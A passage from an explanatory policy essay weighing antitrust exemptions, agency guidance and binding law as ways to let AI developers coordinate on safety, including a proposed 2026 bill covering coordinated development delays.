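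New guidelines would help developers predict what federal enforcers will do, but they wouldn't stop anyone else from suing. The *Buist* subscribers could continue their case even if the Justice Department gave the alleged slowdown written approval, though the judge might find the Department's reasoning persuasive. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' laws. They may also be less willing to approve categories of conduct in advance. The law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that states, in comments on the inquiry, opposed fixed safe harbors for information sharing and preferred to examine all the circumstances.

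### Exemption, guidance or binding law

Supporters of an exemption argue that only Congress can stop those other lawsuits. In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that respond to listed dangers by sharing information or coordinating delays in developing or releasing AI. The dangers include help with biological weapons and a substantial loss of human ability to oversee AI. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address such a danger. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the Department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the danger worse.

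The Just Security article cites a good precedent, although its writers had developed an earlier version of the proposal and so are not neutral. In April 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption. The article also cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter foreign companies copying their models. That testimony is evidence that companies are cautious about sharing information, which may well be lawful already. It is weaker evidence on whether they should be free to limit their output.

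The safeguards the article lists do not include a search for less restrictive alternatives. A six-month halt might therefore qualify as easily as the rewritten clause if its only purpose were to address a listed danger. Congress could fix this by borrowing the test in the Defense Production Act or by requiring companies to explain in their notice why a narrower delay would not work.

Those who prefer guidance think an exemption is unnecessary or would do more harm than good. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Several of the Chamber's experts favored business review letters or other guidance, partly because agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. One asked for prompt answers, and another wished for more confidence in today's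 agencies. The case for guidance is strongest for testing and incident reports, where the main obstacle is companies' fear of a lawsuit they would probably win. It is much weaker for a joint stop, because the agencies can't change the per se rule or the decision against the engineers.

A third group wants the government to set the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency instead of relying on laws written for other industries and purposes. Amodei now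 also proposes binding rules, and the White House is considering making the voluntary safety accord that several AI companies signed in September legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Binding law has a large advantage over both of the other options, because it would also apply to a developer that refused to join an agreement. However carefully the four developers in the example drafted their clause, a fifth company could still train the model they were worried about. The main disadvantage of a law is delay. Even the cybersecurity exemption, which the agencies supported, came 20 months after their statement. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. That is a reason to consider an exemption for narrow, triggered limits, with an expiry date so that the companies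 have to return to Congress to keep it.
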